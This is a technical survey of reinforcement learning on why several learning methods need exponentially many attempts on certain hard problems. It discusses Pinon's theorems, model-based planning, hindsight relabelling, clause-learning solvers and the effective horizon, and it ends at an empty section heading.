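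The study drew wider attention in March 2026, when Queen Mary University of London's *AI's game-playing still has flaws, research shows* (2026) marked its publication in the journal *Machine Learning* and Ars Technica covered it in *Figuring out why AIs get flummoxed by some games* (2026). Riis has since shown one way around the problem in a demonstration on Queen Mary University of London's *NIM* page. A network given only the current position stays near chance, while one also given the previous position can learn a local rule. If the opponent has just disturbed a balanced position, the player only needs to cancel the change.

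The limit in Pinon's theorem has a different cause, since the scores carry no information about the password. In Nim, the network sees the whole position, which contains the answer. If we replace the value network with the formula, the same program plays perfectly by looking one move ahead. The number of transitions isn't the obstacle either, since a program working backwards from the empty board could label all 645,120 seven-heap positions in moments. The Nim results are experimental, so a better network or input could overturn them, whereas no choice of network affects the theorem.

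### When the planner learns its own simulator

MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, is not given the rules. It learns a model to search with, training it to predict rewards along the actions actually played without checking whether the predicted states are right, so the model does not have to reproduce every pixel of an image. But Jiang (2024) showed in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* that a simplified version of this training objective, the multi-step reward prediction loss, can make the training data almost useless.

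In Jiang's example, an attempt has H steps, each with two possible actions, L and R. In the true environment, only the last action affects the reward, which is 1 for L and 0 for R. The state at each step is the same whatever the agent did before. In a wrong model, the state records all the actions so far. This model predicts the same rewards as the true environment, except that it predicts a reward of 100 for choosing R at every step.

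If the data come from random play, the reward prediction loss differs between the two models only on attempts that consist entirely of Rs. Each attempt has probability 2^(−H) of doing so. At H = 50, the chance that a million attempts include even one such sequence is less than one in a billion. Ruling out the wrong model therefore takes exponentially many samples in H. A planner using that model would play all Rs, with a predicted reward of 100 and an actual reward of 0.

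A model trained to predict the next state by standard maximum likelihood needs only polynomially many samples. The first time an agent plays R, the wrong model predicts a state that records an R, but the real state doesn't record it. The reward prediction loss doesn't measure this error because it doesn't compare next states.

Jiang anticipates the objection that random play visits very few of the wrong model's states, so the data may cover too little. However, maximum likelihood succeeds on the same data. MuZero's models also have their own internal states, so a model can represent a history that doesn't exist in the real environment, even when the data cover every real state. An agent that kept collecting data would try the all-R plan and discover this mistake at once. But a flexible model could make the same mistake about any sequence the agent had not yet tried, and there are exponentially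 many of those.

When outcomes are random, training can select a wrong model even with unlimited data. In a second example, the first step leads with equal probability to state A, where action L gives a reward of 1 and R gives 0, or to state C, where the rewards are reversed. A wrong model predicts that the first step always leads to a state B, where either action gives 1/2. The true model samples A or C independently of the state that actually occurred, so its reward prediction is wrong half the time and its average squared error is 1/2. The wrong model always predicts 1/2, so its error is only 1/4. Training therefore selects the wrong model, which predicts a value of 1/2 for the best policy (L in A and R in C), when its true value is 1.

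## Which methods escape the limit, and what does each require?

Jiang's example shows what a learner can lose by ignoring the next state during training. The methods in Pinon's class also make little use of that state. The theorem sets no limit on methods that use it more, though these may still fail. In their preprint, Pinon and colleagues list several ways to escape the limit, but add that not all of them would necessarily solve the hard problems efficiently.

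### Treating every outcome as a goal

A goal-conditioned policy takes the state to be reached as an extra input. Hindsight relabelling produces its training data as follows:

1. The agent plays an attempt, aiming at some goal or at none.
2. For each step t, the learner picks a later state g from the same attempt.
3. It stores the state at step t together with g as the input, and the action taken at step t as the label, as if the agent had been trying to reach g.
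4. A network learns to predict the label from the input. It is then an inverse dynamics model.
5. To act, the agent gives the network its current state and the state it wants to reach, and takes the predicted action.

An attempt of 50 steps passes through 51 states, which form 1,275 pairs of an earlier and a later state. Even if the attempt earned no reward, each pair can serve as a training example of how to get from the earlier state to the later one. *Reward-Conditioned Policies* (Kumar, Peng and Levine, 2019) applies the same idea to scores, treating a low-scoring attempt as a good demonstration of how to get that low score.

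The theorem doesn't cover these methods because their training uses later states, including the final one, as inputs, and simulated transitions cannot replace those states. The toy method from the proof is a minimal version of this approach.

The method needs a goal. The toy method finds its own, but in other systems the designer specifies the goal or a higher-level policy proposes one. The network must also generalise, as the toy method's rules did.

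### Estimating what can be reached from where

A universal value function, Q(s, a, g), estimates the chance of reaching state g after taking action a in state s, rather than predicting an action. It satisfies a Bellman equation. Each possible next state contributes 1 if it is g, and otherwise the highest value of any action there for the same goal. Q(s, a, g) is the average of these contributions, weighted by the probability of each next state.

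Suppose an attempt goes from state A through B to C and earns no reward. If all values start at zero, ordinary Q-learning changes none of them. If C is treated as the goal, the step from B to C gets a target of 1, and the step from A to B then gets the value just learned for B as its target. If B is treated as the goal, the step from A to B gets a target of 1 immediately.

Some systems learn such a function without the Bellman equation. They train a network to distinguish states that really came later in an attempt from states drawn at random, so a high score means that g is a likely future state. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang and Bortkiewicz, 2025) uses a method of this kind, called contrastive RL, to study network depth. It tests networks with up to 1,024 layers, while most work in reinforcement learning uses two to five. The agents got no rewards or demonstrations.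 They had to explore simulated locomotion and manipulation tasks from scratch, then reach the goals they were given. Added depth raised performance by a factor of 2 to 50, and the deeper networks also learned different kinds of behaviour. This is good evidence that agents can learn to reach goals without a reward signal. However, the experimenters supplied the goals, so the agents never had to work out which states were worth reaching.

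Universal value functions fall outside the class because, like goal-conditioned policies, they take a future state as an input. Pinon did not test one on the hard problems, but he proved that learning state-to-state reachability can still take exponential time on a different family of problems.

### Luck mistaken for skill

Both of these routes evaluate an action by what happened after it, which is a mistake if the outcome was partly luck. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows the problem with a gambling task that has one decision and three actions. The safe action always pays 1. One gamble pays 1 half the time but averages −2.5, so its other outcomes average −6. The other gamble also loses on average and never pays exactly 1.

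Suppose an agent tries each action 200 times and then trains a policy to imitate whatever led to a reward of 1. It finds 300 such attempts, 200 with the safe action and 100 with the lucky gamble. The trained policy therefore gambles one time in three, and its average reward is

2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) = −0.17

although a sure 1 was available. More data doesn't help, because the proportions stay the same.

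Universal value functions can have the same error if all their goals come from relabelling. If an action reaches g half the time, the learner may store its successes with g as the goal, but it stores each miss with the state the action reached as the goal. Every example of this action with goal g then has a target of 1, so the learned value is 1 instead of 1/2. To correct this, the training data must include failed attempts to reach g, with g kept as the goal.

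Paster and colleagues proved that this kind of imitation reliably achieves the requested outcome if and only if that outcome is independent of how the random events turned out. The gambling task violates this condition, because a reward of 1 after a gamble means that the gamble paid off. Their method, ESPER, groups the trajectories into clusters, using an adversarial training objective that penalises groupings that help a model predict the next state. It then replaces each trajectory's return with the average of its cluster. If each action forms its own cluster, the lucky gambles are labelled −2.5, so a policy asked for a return of 1 imitates only the safe action.

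The table compares three methods on fixed datasets from tasks with random outcomes. They include a Decision Transformer, a network that predicts actions from a requested return and past states and actions, and Conservative Q-Learning, a value-based method. Each score is the best average reward the method achieved, where 1 is the maximum.

| Task | Decision Transformer | Conservative Q-Learning | ESPER |
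|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Connect Four, against an opponent that sometimes fails to block | 0.8 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| Simplified version of the puzzle game 2048 | 0.57 | 0.7 | 0.81 |

The Connect Four row is uncertain, since Paster and colleagues also write that the return-conditioned agent never exceeded 0.2 there. In the game 2048, the Decision Transformer did as well with 5 per cent of the data as with all five million steps. Conservative Q-Learning, a value-based method of the kind the theorem limits, solves the gambling task because it averages over good and bad luck. It thereby avoids an error that some of the escaping methods make. ESPER avoids it too, but it has to learn a model of the dynamics, and its adversarial training can be sensitive to settings.

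Training one policy for many goals causes another problem. *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha et al., 2022) shows that relabelling followed by imitation amounts to two steps. The first averages the agent's behaviour across all its goals, and the second gives more weight to actions that tend to reach the given goal. The second step improves the policy, but the first can make it worse by a larger amount.

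For example, suppose that the action "left" reaches goal 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise goal 2, and that "right" does the reverse. The agent goes left 90 per cent of the time when pursuing goal 1, and right 90 per cent of the time when pursuing goal 2. If it pursues both goals equally often, the pooled data contain equal numbers of lefts and rights. Among the attempts that reached goal 1, 60 per cent went left, so the new policy for goal 1 goes left only 60 per cent of the time. Its success rate falls from 58 to 52 per cent. If left always reached goal 1 and right always reached goal 2, the reweighting would remove every right turn for goal 1 and do no harm.

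In the example that Eysenbach and colleagues constructed, the reward fell by about 13 per cent. They also proved that repeating the procedure can make the policy worse every time, and that larger networks or datasets do not fix this. A modified version of the method guarantees improvement under some assumptions.

Russo (2026) proved in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* that when there is only one criterion of success, an agent that exactly imitates its own successful attempts never lowers its success rate. The gambling result is consistent with this, since "success" there meant a reward of exactly 1, and imitation raised the chance of that from 50 to 83 per cent. The average reward was poor because scoring exactly 1 was the wrong objective. Russo warns that keeping only the trajectories whose return exceeds some threshold carries the same risk.

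One round of imitating successes can improve a policy very little. In Russo's example, two actions succeed with probabilities of 0.495 and 0.505. An agent that starts by choosing between them with equal probability succeeds half the time. After one round of imitating its successes, it chooses the better action with probability 0.505 and succeeds 50.005 per cent of the time, which closes only 1 per cent of the gap to the best policy. Brun and Sun (2026) proved in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* that repeated rounds eventually lead to the best policy among those that use only actions the starting policy sometimes takes. In Russo's example, each round multiplies the odds of the better action by 0.505/0.495, so the agent needs about 230 rounds to choose that action 99 per cent of the time.

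These guarantees assume exact success rates and don't count the attempts needed to measure them, which are what matter on the hard problems. One round with exact success rates would solve the lock branch, because every successful attempt there plays the hidden word. But at long horizons, random play almost never produces a success to imitate.

Return-conditioned policies such as the Decision Transformer have the same weakness. Pinon and colleagues list them among the methods that escape the class, but the formal definition appears to include them. These policies train on states, actions and rewards, all of which are in the interface's dataset, and never use the final state, so the password argument applies to them. Methods that condition on the state they reached instead of the return do escape the class.

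### Following the gradient through a model

Planners that use a smooth model can find out how to change an entire plan from one simulated run. The procedure is:

1. Train a network on past transitions to predict the next state and reward from the current state and action.
2. Choose an initial plan, a list of actions a0, a1 and so on, which must be real numbers.
3. Run the plan through the network and add up the predicted rewards.
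4. Use the chain rule to calculate how the total would change if each action changed slightly.
5. Move every action a little in the direction that raises the total, and repeat from step 3.

Suppose a vehicle starts at position 0, each action adds its own value to the position, and after three actions the reward is −(x − 10)², where x is the final position. When all three actions are 0, the derivative of the reward with respect to each is 20. A gradient step with step size 0.1 changes each action to 2 and the final position to 6. The derivative is then 8, so a second step changes each action to 2.8 and the final position to 8.4. A planner that could only query the model would have to vary the actions separately to learn which way to change each one.

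The same gradients can train a policy instead of a single plan. Other methods fit the value function's gradient with respect to the state as well as its value. This gives a stronger learning signal because the gradient shows which changes to a state would increase its value.

The theorem doesn't apply to backpropagation through the model, because the theorem covers methods that see only the model's outputs, and backpropagation also uses its internal computations. The method requires smooth dynamics, and Pinon notes that researchers mostly use it where the dynamics are approximately smooth, as in low-level robot control. Long horizons also make it difficult, because the chain rule multiplies one factor for every step. Over 50 steps, the gradient shrinks about 70,000-fold if each factor is 0.8 and grows about 9,000-fold if each is 1.2.

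On the hard problems, a planner of this kind could first let each choice take any value between 0 and 1. Whether it then found the word would depend on how its reward network predicted rewards for cases it had never observed. In the training data, lock attempts with about half their marks right earn 0, and free-branch attempts with every mark right earn 1. If the network's prediction rose steadily between these cases, its gradient would push every choice in the right direction. Another network could fit the same data as well by predicting 0 almost everywhere and jumping to 1 at the end, but its gradient would be close to zero. Planners using either network are outside the class, but only the first would solve the problem. Pinon's experiments did not test this approach.

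### Handing the rules to a solver

A symbolic planner needs a model made of explicit rules, which a person writes or a program learns from data. The planner searches for a plan by reasoning about these rules.

Solvers for Boolean satisfiability, the problem of finding true-or-false values that meet a list of constraints, show what the rules add. The standard method, conflict-driven clause learning, assigns values one at a time until a constraint fails. It then works out which earlier choices caused the failure and adds a new constraint that forbids them. Take a problem with 50 variables, two of whose constraints are

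- x1 is false or x5 is true
- x1 is false or x5 is false

If the solver sets x1 to true, the constraints require x5 to be both true and false. The solver combines these constraints and deduces that x1 must be false. This one failure rules out 2^49 assignments, half of the total. A method that learned only that its attempt had scored 0 would have ruled out only one assignment.

Planners that read the rules instead of sampling from them fall outside Pinon's class. His experiments with a solver-based planner show that this approach can work on the hard family.

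The method needs rules in a form the solver can use. Pinon gives an example where this fails, a request for a picture in which the fruit rests on the table. Nobody can usefully write that requirement as constraints on raw pixels, so a learned component would first have to turn the pixels into objects. Some research uses planning in a learned abstract space of this kind. Even with perfect rules, the search may take too long, since no known method solves every satisfiability problem in polynomial time. The solver also learns only by deduction, so it cannot generalise from examples as a neural network does.

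### Learning how to learn

The last route is to replace the hand-written learning rule with one learned from other tasks, an approach called meta-reinforcement learning. In its simplest form:

1. The designer collects many related tasks.
2. A network with memory plays several attempts at one task. Its input is the full record of what has happened in that task so far, including final states.
3. Training changes the network's weights to raise its total reward over those attempts, across all the tasks.
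4. On a new task, the weights stay fixed, and the network adapts only through its memory.

If the tasks were the hard problems with many different hidden words, a trained network could play any word the first time it entered the lock branch, read from the marks which choices were wrong, and play the corrected word the next time. It would need two lock attempts at any horizon for which it had learned the rule.

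The theorem does not apply to the trained network because the network reads the final state and has learned which mark belongs to which choice. The symmetry condition forbids this.

The difficulty then moves to training the network. If the outer training also uses only rewards, the network improves only after some attempt opens a lock, and at H = 50 random play almost never opens one. The designer would have to start with short words, where lucky guesses are common, or provide worked examples.

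Other systems learn only part of the algorithm, such as the starting weights or a replacement for the Bellman equation. Pinon also includes foundation models (large networks trained on broad data) when they map a problem directly to a solution. He warns that a learned algorithm may be brittle on problems unlike those it was trained on.

### When a model only supplies more data

Agents that learn to pursue many goals may acquire a model of the world even if their designers don't include one. Richens and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any sufficiently capable and general goal-directed agent must have learned such a model, encoded in its internal activations. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the result to random environments and to agents that observe only part of the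 state. These results don't show how efficiently an agent can become capable.

A method that has a model can still belong to the class. Dyna-style methods learn a model but use it only to generate extra transitions for a model-free learner, so the exponential bound applies to them in full.

Dyna-style methods are usually meant to save real samples on ordinary tasks, and the results there are also mixed. *Stealing That Free Lunch* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2025) tests a popular one, Model-Based Policy Optimization (MBPO). MBPO trains a group of neural networks to predict transitions, simulates short continuations from states in its replay buffer, and uses the results to train Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a model-free learner. By default, 95 per cent of each training batch is synthetic. Without the synthetic data, MBPO is the same as SAC, so comparing the two isolates the effect of that data.

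MBPO learned faster than SAC and reached higher scores on six simulated robot tasks from OpenAI Gym, a standard benchmark. With the same settings, it did badly on fifteen tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, which has similar tasks and uses the same physics engine. On six of the fifteen, MBPO never improved on a random policy, while SAC made immediate progress. On the other nine, it learned more slowly than SAC or at best kept pace. A second Dyna-style method, Aligned Latent Models, also failed on those six tasks but performed well once Barkley and Fridovich-Keil removed its synthetic data.

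Errors in the learned model explain part of this. On the Gym tasks, the model's error fell well below 25 per cent of the size of the quantity it was predicting. On the six failed tasks it stayed above 25 per cent, and on the tasks with a one-legged hopping robot it stayed above 100 per cent. When Barkley and Fridovich-Keil replaced the learned model with the real simulator, the agent made progress on tasks where it had failed completely, but on four of the six tasks tested it still did not consistently learn faster than SAC.

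They also tested whether the learner was the cause. MBPO makes twenty training updates for each real step, while SAC makes one, and so many updates can leave a network less able to learn anything new. Periodically resetting the learner's networks helped MBPO on some tasks, including two with a four-legged robot, where it overtook SAC without resets. But when both methods used resets, SAC did better on most tasks.

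Not all Dyna-style methods fail this way. DreamerV3, which trains its policy on imagined trajectories inside a learned model, is among the most sample-efficient methods on the DeepMind tasks. The limit in Pinon's theorem does not depend on model errors or on a network's fading ability to learn, so these losses have a different cause.

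## Does learning to reach any state remove the difficulty?

Goal-reaching methods do well on the two-branch problems because every failed attempt ends in a state that records which choices were wrong. Without such a record, learning to reach arbitrary states can fail to help at all. Pinon, Jungers and Delvenne (2025) prove this in *Theoretical Barriers in Bellman-Based Reinforcement Learning* for a method that combines universal value functions with hindsight relabelling.

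The new problems are also hard for a different reason. In the two-branch problems, the learner has to discover a password that is part of the dynamics. The new problems all have the same dynamics, and the learner has the complete rules from the start. The difficulty is working out from those rules whether a given state can still lead to success.

### A logic puzzle as a sequence of choices

The new problems are instances of Boolean satisfiability. Each constraint, or clause, is a list of variables or their negations joined by "or", and a solution has to make every clause true. Here is an instance with three variables:

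- x1 or x2
- x1 or x3
- not x2 or not x3

Here 1 means true and 0 means false. If x1 is 0, the first two clauses require x2 and x3 to be 1, which violates the third clause. So x1 must be 1, and the solutions are 100, 101 and 110.

To turn this into a reinforcement learning task, we let the agent set the variables one at a time in a fixed order. The state consists of the clauses and the values chosen so far, and the reward is 1 at the end if every clause is true and 0 otherwise. The optimal value of a partial assignment is 1 if it can be completed to make every clause true, and 0 otherwise. In the example, the partial assignments 1 and 11 have value 1, while the partial assignment 0 and the full assignment 111 have value 0.

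### Discarding candidate value functions

Pinon and colleagues analyse an algorithm that keeps a set of candidate value functions and gradually discards the wrong ones. Each candidate takes the clauses and a partial assignment and returns 1 or 0. The algorithm works like this:

1. It builds an assignment one variable at a time. To choose the next value, it counts the candidates that give 1 to the assignment extended by 0, and those that give 1 to the assignment extended by 1. It picks 0 or 1 with probabilities proportional to these counts, or flips a coin if both are zero.
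2. If the complete assignment solves the puzzle, it stops.
3. If not, it discards every candidate that gave 1 to the complete assignment.
4. It also discards every candidate that violates the Bellman equation somewhere along the attempt. The equation here requires the value of a partial assignment to equal the larger of the values of its two extensions.
5. It starts a new attempt with the remaining candidates.

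The initial set represents what the learner knows beforehand, whether a person supplied that knowledge or the learner acquired it by training on other puzzles.

Suppose the set for the three-variable puzzle holds two candidates, an optimal one and a mistaken one that gives a value of 1 to the partial assignment 0 and a value of 0 to everything else. The first attempt begins with 0 or 1 with equal probability. If it begins with 1, it solves the puzzle. If it begins with 0, it fails, and the mistaken candidate violates the Bellman equation because it gives a value of 1 to 0 but a value of 0 to both 00 and 01. The algorithm discards that candidate and succeeds on the second attempt, so it needs 1.5 attempts on average.

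### Joining the puzzles

Suppose we combine the clauses of K puzzles that share no variables into one list, and order the variables so that the first variable of every puzzle comes before the rest. With three puzzles A, B and C, the order is a1, b1, c1, a2, a3, b2, b3, c2, c3. Let A and C be copies of the puzzle above, which require a1 and c1 to be 1. Let B be the same puzzle with its first variable negated, so that b1 must be 0. A solution must then begin with the word 101.

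Pinon and colleagues prove that the algorithm needs at least 2^(K−1) attempts on average to solve the joined puzzle, under five assumptions:

1. Each candidate for the joined puzzle combines one candidate from each small puzzle, and gives 1 only when all of them do. The set contains every such combination.
2. In each small puzzle, exactly one value of the first variable can lead to a solution.
3. Each candidate for a small puzzle gives 1 to exactly one value of its first variable.
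4. In each small puzzle, at least half of the candidates give 1 to the wrong first value.
5. Once a candidate has given 0 to a partial assignment, it gives 0 to every extension of it.

Each of the three puzzles has one optimal and one mistaken candidate, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. Each combination gives 1 to exactly one three-bit opening word, a different one for each combination. Suppose the first attempt opens with 000. The table shows the values the candidates give along the way.

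| Candidate's word | Value of 0 | Value of 00 | Value of 000 | Value after a2 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | discarded |
| 001 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | kept |
| 010 or 011 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | kept |
| any word starting with 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | kept |

The failed attempt does not rule out the candidate with the word 001, because the 1 that candidate assigns to 00 matches the 1 it assigns to 001, an extension the attempt did not include. All four candidates whose words start with 0 are wrong because a1 must be 1, but the failure rules out only one of them. The next attempt is therefore a choice among seven equally likely words.

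The general proof works the same way. By assumptions 1 and 3, every candidate has one opening word of K bits. The algorithm opens with a given word with a probability equal to the share of candidates that have it. Suppose it has just failed with the word u, and consider a candidate with a different word w. As long as u agrees with w, the candidate gives 1 to the partial assignment and to exactly one of its extensions, so the Bellman equation holds. From the first disagreement on, the candidate gives 0 to everything, by assumption 5, so both sides of the equation are 0. It also correctly gives 0 to the failed assignment. A failure can therefore discard only candidates whose word is u.

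By assumption 4, the correct word starts with the smallest share, possibly tied. After t failures, at least 2^K − t words, including the correct one, still have shares at least as large as the correct word's. The chance that the next attempt opens correctly is therefore at most 1/(2^K − t). At best, the algorithm does as well as drawing words at random without replacement, which takes (2^K + 1)/2 draws on average.

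For K = 3 that is 4.5 attempts, the same as solving the three puzzles one after another at 1.5 attempts each. For K = 20, the joined puzzle takes about 524,000 attempts on average, while solving the puzzles one after another takes 30.

### Why reachability adds nothing here

To test hindsight relabelling, Pinon and colleagues add a last step to each attempt, which leads to a state called True if the assignment solves the puzzle and to one called False otherwise. The goal is to reach True. The candidates are now universal value functions that return 1 for "reachable" and 0 for "not reachable". After each failure, the algorithm applies the Bellman equation with True as the goal, and also with every later state of the attempt as the goal.

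The extra goals are of two types, and neither teaches the algorithm anything:

- **Partial assignments.** Whether one partial assignment can lead to another is obvious, since the longer one has to begin with the shorter one. A sixth assumption gives every candidate this knowledge from the start, so these equations never rule a candidate out.
- **The state False.** A seventh assumption requires each candidate to give 1 wherever False really can be reached. After a failed attempt, False could evidently be reached from every state along the way, so all the candidates pass.

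That leaves the equation for the goal True, which is the same as before, so the bound of 2^(K−1) attempts follows again. The seventh assumption is easy to satisfy, since any candidate under which False is reachable from every state meets it.

The toy method from the first theorem would do no better, because these puzzles have no free branch where it could observe the rewarding state. Until it solves the puzzle, the only final state it has observed is False.

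Relabelling fails because the final state contains little information. If the final state also included which of the K puzzles the attempt had solved, each possible result could serve as a separate goal. With the candidates in the example, one failed attempt would then be enough to identify which opening choices were wrong. Pinon and colleagues accept this point, and note that universal value functions, as originally defined, can take abstract goals as well as future states, which might avoid the limit. But a person or a learning process would then have to choose the goals, and they leave open which space of goals would work.

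### Learning a clause from each failure

The joined puzzle is easy for a solver based on clause learning. Pinon and colleagues analyse a minimal solver of this kind, which sets the variables in the same fixed order as the value-based algorithm. It gives each variable the value 0 unless a clause requires 1. If one clause requires 0 and another requires 1, it combines them by resolution, which turns "x or P" and "not x or Q" into "P or Q". It then adds the new clause to its list and starts again.

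On the joined puzzle with three parts, this takes five attempts:

1. The solver sets a1, b1 and c1 to 0, so a2 must be 1. For a3, "a1 or a3" requires 1 and "not a2 or not a3" requires 0. The solver deduces "a1 or not a2".
2. It sets a1, b1 and c1 to 0 again. Now "a1 or a2" requires a2 to be 1 and the new clause requires 0. The solver deduces "a1", so a1 must be 1.
3. With a1 = 1, puzzles A and B cause no trouble. Puzzle C fails at c3 as A did at a3, and the solver deduces "c1 or not c2".
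4. Puzzle C fails at c2, and the solver deduces "c1".
5. The solver begins with 101 and finishes.

The deduction that a1 must be 1 rules out four of the eight opening words, whereas the value-based algorithm's first failure ruled out one.

Pinon and colleagues prove that a joined puzzle takes at most as many failures as its parts take in total when solved separately. No clause mentions variables from two different puzzles, so any two conflicting clauses belong to the same puzzle, as does the clause the solver deduces from them. Each failure therefore advances exactly one puzzle by one step. If 20 puzzles each take two failures alone, the joined puzzle takes at most 40.

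Pinon points out that the learned clauses act as a value function, since a partial assignment that violates one of them has value 0. But the solver gets these values from the reasons an assignment failed, while the Bellman equation passes back only the values. In the example, the Bellman equation can pass back that 000 has value 0, but not that a1 is the reason.

The theorem about the solver doesn't imply that the separate puzzles are easy. Pinon describes one type that is hard for clause learning. In this type, each variable of a simple puzzle stands for the parity of a group of hidden bits, and the solver has to work with the bits. A learner that discovered the parities could help the solver.

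### How much rests on the assumptions

The first theorem covers a whole class of methods, while the new results cover only two algorithms. Pinon writes that he analysed one representative algorithm because this makes the analysis easier to read, at the cost of generality. Pinon and colleagues believe that the limitation extends to deep Q-learning, actor-critic methods and AlphaZero, but they offer no proof or experiment for this.

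The result for the algorithm may not carry over to a neural network. The algorithm discards hypotheses, which is an idealised form of Bayesian learning, and a failure affects only the candidates whose word it has just tried. A network uses the same weights for many words, so a training step after one failure also changes its scores for words it has never tried. If the network keeps something like a separate estimate for each small puzzle, these changes might help it find the faulty choice or might mislead it, and the theorem doesn't determine which.

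Assumption 4, which says that the prior is no better than a coin flip on every first choice, matters most. Suppose instead that a share q of the candidates for each puzzle give 1 to the correct first value. The first attempt then opens correctly with probability q^K. For 50 puzzles the probabilities are:

| Share of correct candidates (q) | Chance that the first attempt opens correctly |
|---|---|
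| 0.5 | 1 in 1.1 × 10^15 |
| 0.6 | 1 in 120 billion |
| 0.9 | 1 in 194 |
| 0.99 | 61% |

Discarding candidates can only improve these odds on later attempts. Pinon and colleagues write that improving the prior does not address the core limitation. They are right in the sense that the chance still shrinks exponentially with K for any q below 1, but at q = 0.99 it would take several hundred joined puzzles to cause serious trouble. Their better argument is that someone looking for hard problems can join small puzzles on which a given prior does no better than guessing.

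The order of the variables matters too. If the agent set all the variables of puzzle A before starting on B, the algorithm in the example would need at most K failures. A wrong value for a1 would show up at a2, before any other puzzle could mask it, and the algorithm would discard every candidate with that value at once. An agent free to choose which variable to set next could avoid this difficulty by finishing one puzzle at a time, if it could tell which variables belong together. Clause learning succeeds even with the unfavourable order.

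Better information about values, however, doesn't help. *Counterexamples to RL approaches blending search and learning for problem-solving* (Pinon, Delvenne and Jungers, 2024) gives an earlier version of the theorem in which the algorithm receives the true value of every partial assignment it reaches from the K-th choice on. The algorithm still needs 2^(K−1) attempts on average, because the true value after any wrong opening word is 0.

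The theorem also does not rely on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that satisfiability takes exponential time in the worst case. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes a refutation of that hypothesis, but this does not affect the proof. The proof counts the attempts of one algorithm and does not establish a limit for the best possible one.

Pinon and colleagues raise the objection that their hard puzzles are special. They reply that practical problems often consist of several sub-problems and that their argument isn't specific to satisfiability, so they expect it to hold for automated theorem proving too. This reply is plausible about the structure of practical problems, but it doesn't address how often the sub-problems are simultaneously independent, unfavourably ordered and hard for a trained prior to predict.

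### Splitting a theorem into subgoals

Many theorem provers divide the work explicitly, which might seem to protect them from this problem. They apply tactics, rules that replace a goal with subgoals that together imply it, until no subgoals remain. A learned value function estimates whether each subgoal is provable, so the prover can get feedback on the parts as well as on the whole.

The 2024 paper by Pinon and colleagues contains a family of problems on which this fails. Each problem has a hidden word b of n bits, where n is a power of 2, and four tactics. Add 0 and Add 1 each append a bit to a list. When the list has n bits, Decompose splits it into halves, and repeated use reduces it to single bits. Check then proves a single bit if it matches the corresponding bit of b.

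Suppose b is 0110 and the prover builds 0010. Two rounds of Decompose produce four subgoals, and Check proves all but the second. If the prover tried all four, the one failure would identify the bit to change.

The algorithm in the paper never gets that far. It abandons an attempt as soon as its value function gives 0 to the new subgoals, and when the list is complete, it receives the true value. For a wrong word the true value is 0, so the attempt ends before the first Decompose. The prover learns only that the word was wrong, and for some b it needs at least 2^(n−1) steps on average, which is 32,768 for 16 bits and about 2.1 billion for 32. (The theorem as printed supplies the true value after only log2 n bits, but the proof requires it after all n.)

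Here an accurate value function hurts the prover by stopping it just before the subgoals that would have revealed the word. A prover that sometimes continued past a hopeless goal could avoid this particular problem, but it would spend effort on proofs it predicts will fail. It would also still depend on the tactics, and Pinon notes that people design the decomposition these provers rely on.

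## How much do ordinary problems resemble the hard ones?

Exponential bounds are common in reinforcement learning theory, but practitioners ignore most of them because a bound on the worst problem in a family may not apply to the problem they want to solve. The same objection applies to Pinon's theorem, since an agent may never face a task in which one particular sequence of 48 choices opens a lock.

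Pinon and colleagues attribute the hardness to three features of their problems:

- Many actions are critical, so a single wrong one spoils the attempt.
- The learner does not know the effects of these actions in advance.
- One binary reward merges all the effects into a single yes or no.

The task becomes easy if any one of these is missing. If a task of 1,000 steps has only ten critical choices between two actions, random play succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. A learner that can read the marks needs to fail only once, and a learner whose reward is the number of correct choices can find them one at a time.

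Some ordinary tasks have all three features to some degree. A chemist developing a twenty-stage synthesis who can test only the final product faces a similar problem. But Pinon and colleagues give no general condition for when a problem has enough of these features to be hard, and most tasks fall somewhere in between. In chess, for example, the only reward comes at the end, but many sequences of moves win, and a weak move usually lowers the chance of winning without eliminating it.

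### Looking ahead with random play

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, proposed a measure of difficulty that handles such intermediate cases, at least when the dynamics are deterministic. It comes from a very simple learner called GORP (Greedy Over Random Policy), which fixes the actions of an attempt one at a time:

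1. List every possible sequence of k actions for the next k steps.
2. For each sequence, play m attempts that start with the actions fixed so far, continue with the sequence, and finish with random actions.
3. Average the total rewards of those m attempts.
4. Fix the first action of the sequence with the best average, and repeat from step 1 until all H actions are fixed.

With A actions available per step, GORP tests all A^k sequences of k actions at each of H steps, making m attempts of H transitions for each sequence. This takes H² × A^k × m transitions in total, or H² × A^(k + log_A m). The effective horizon E is the smallest value of k + log_A m at which GORP finds an optimal policy with probability at least one half. GORP therefore needs H² × A^E transitions, while the worst case for any learner is about H × A^H / 2 transitions.

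Suppose a problem has 50 steps and two actions, and each correct action earns a reward of 1 until the first mistake, after which all rewards are 0. GORP can use k = 1 and m = 1, because a correct next action always leads to a higher total than a wrong one. So E = 1 + log₂ 1 = 1, and GORP needs 50² × 2 = 5,000 transitions. It would need the same number if the whole reward came at the end of the attempt, since it compares only totals.

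Suppose that a single sequence of 50 actions earns a reward of 1 and all others earn 0. After the correct first action, random play succeeds with probability 2^(−49). GORP therefore needs about 2^49 attempts to distinguish the two actions, so E is about 50. The lock branch in Pinon's problems has this structure. At H = 50, it has 48 choices that matter and an effective horizon of about 48, close to the maximum.

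Between these extremes, Laidlaw and colleagues show that the number m of attempts needed grows, leaving out logarithms, like

Q × V / gap²

where Q is the average total that random play achieves after the action in question, V is the best achievable total, and the gap is the difference between the best action's average and the next best. The first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway have three actions per step and an effective horizon of at most 10.2. The formula H² × A^E then gives about 180 million transitions. PPO and DQN (a deep-network version of Q-learning) both solved the task in fewer than 1.5 million, so the bound is more than a hundred times too high. The worst-case figure is above 10^25.

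### How well does it predict success?

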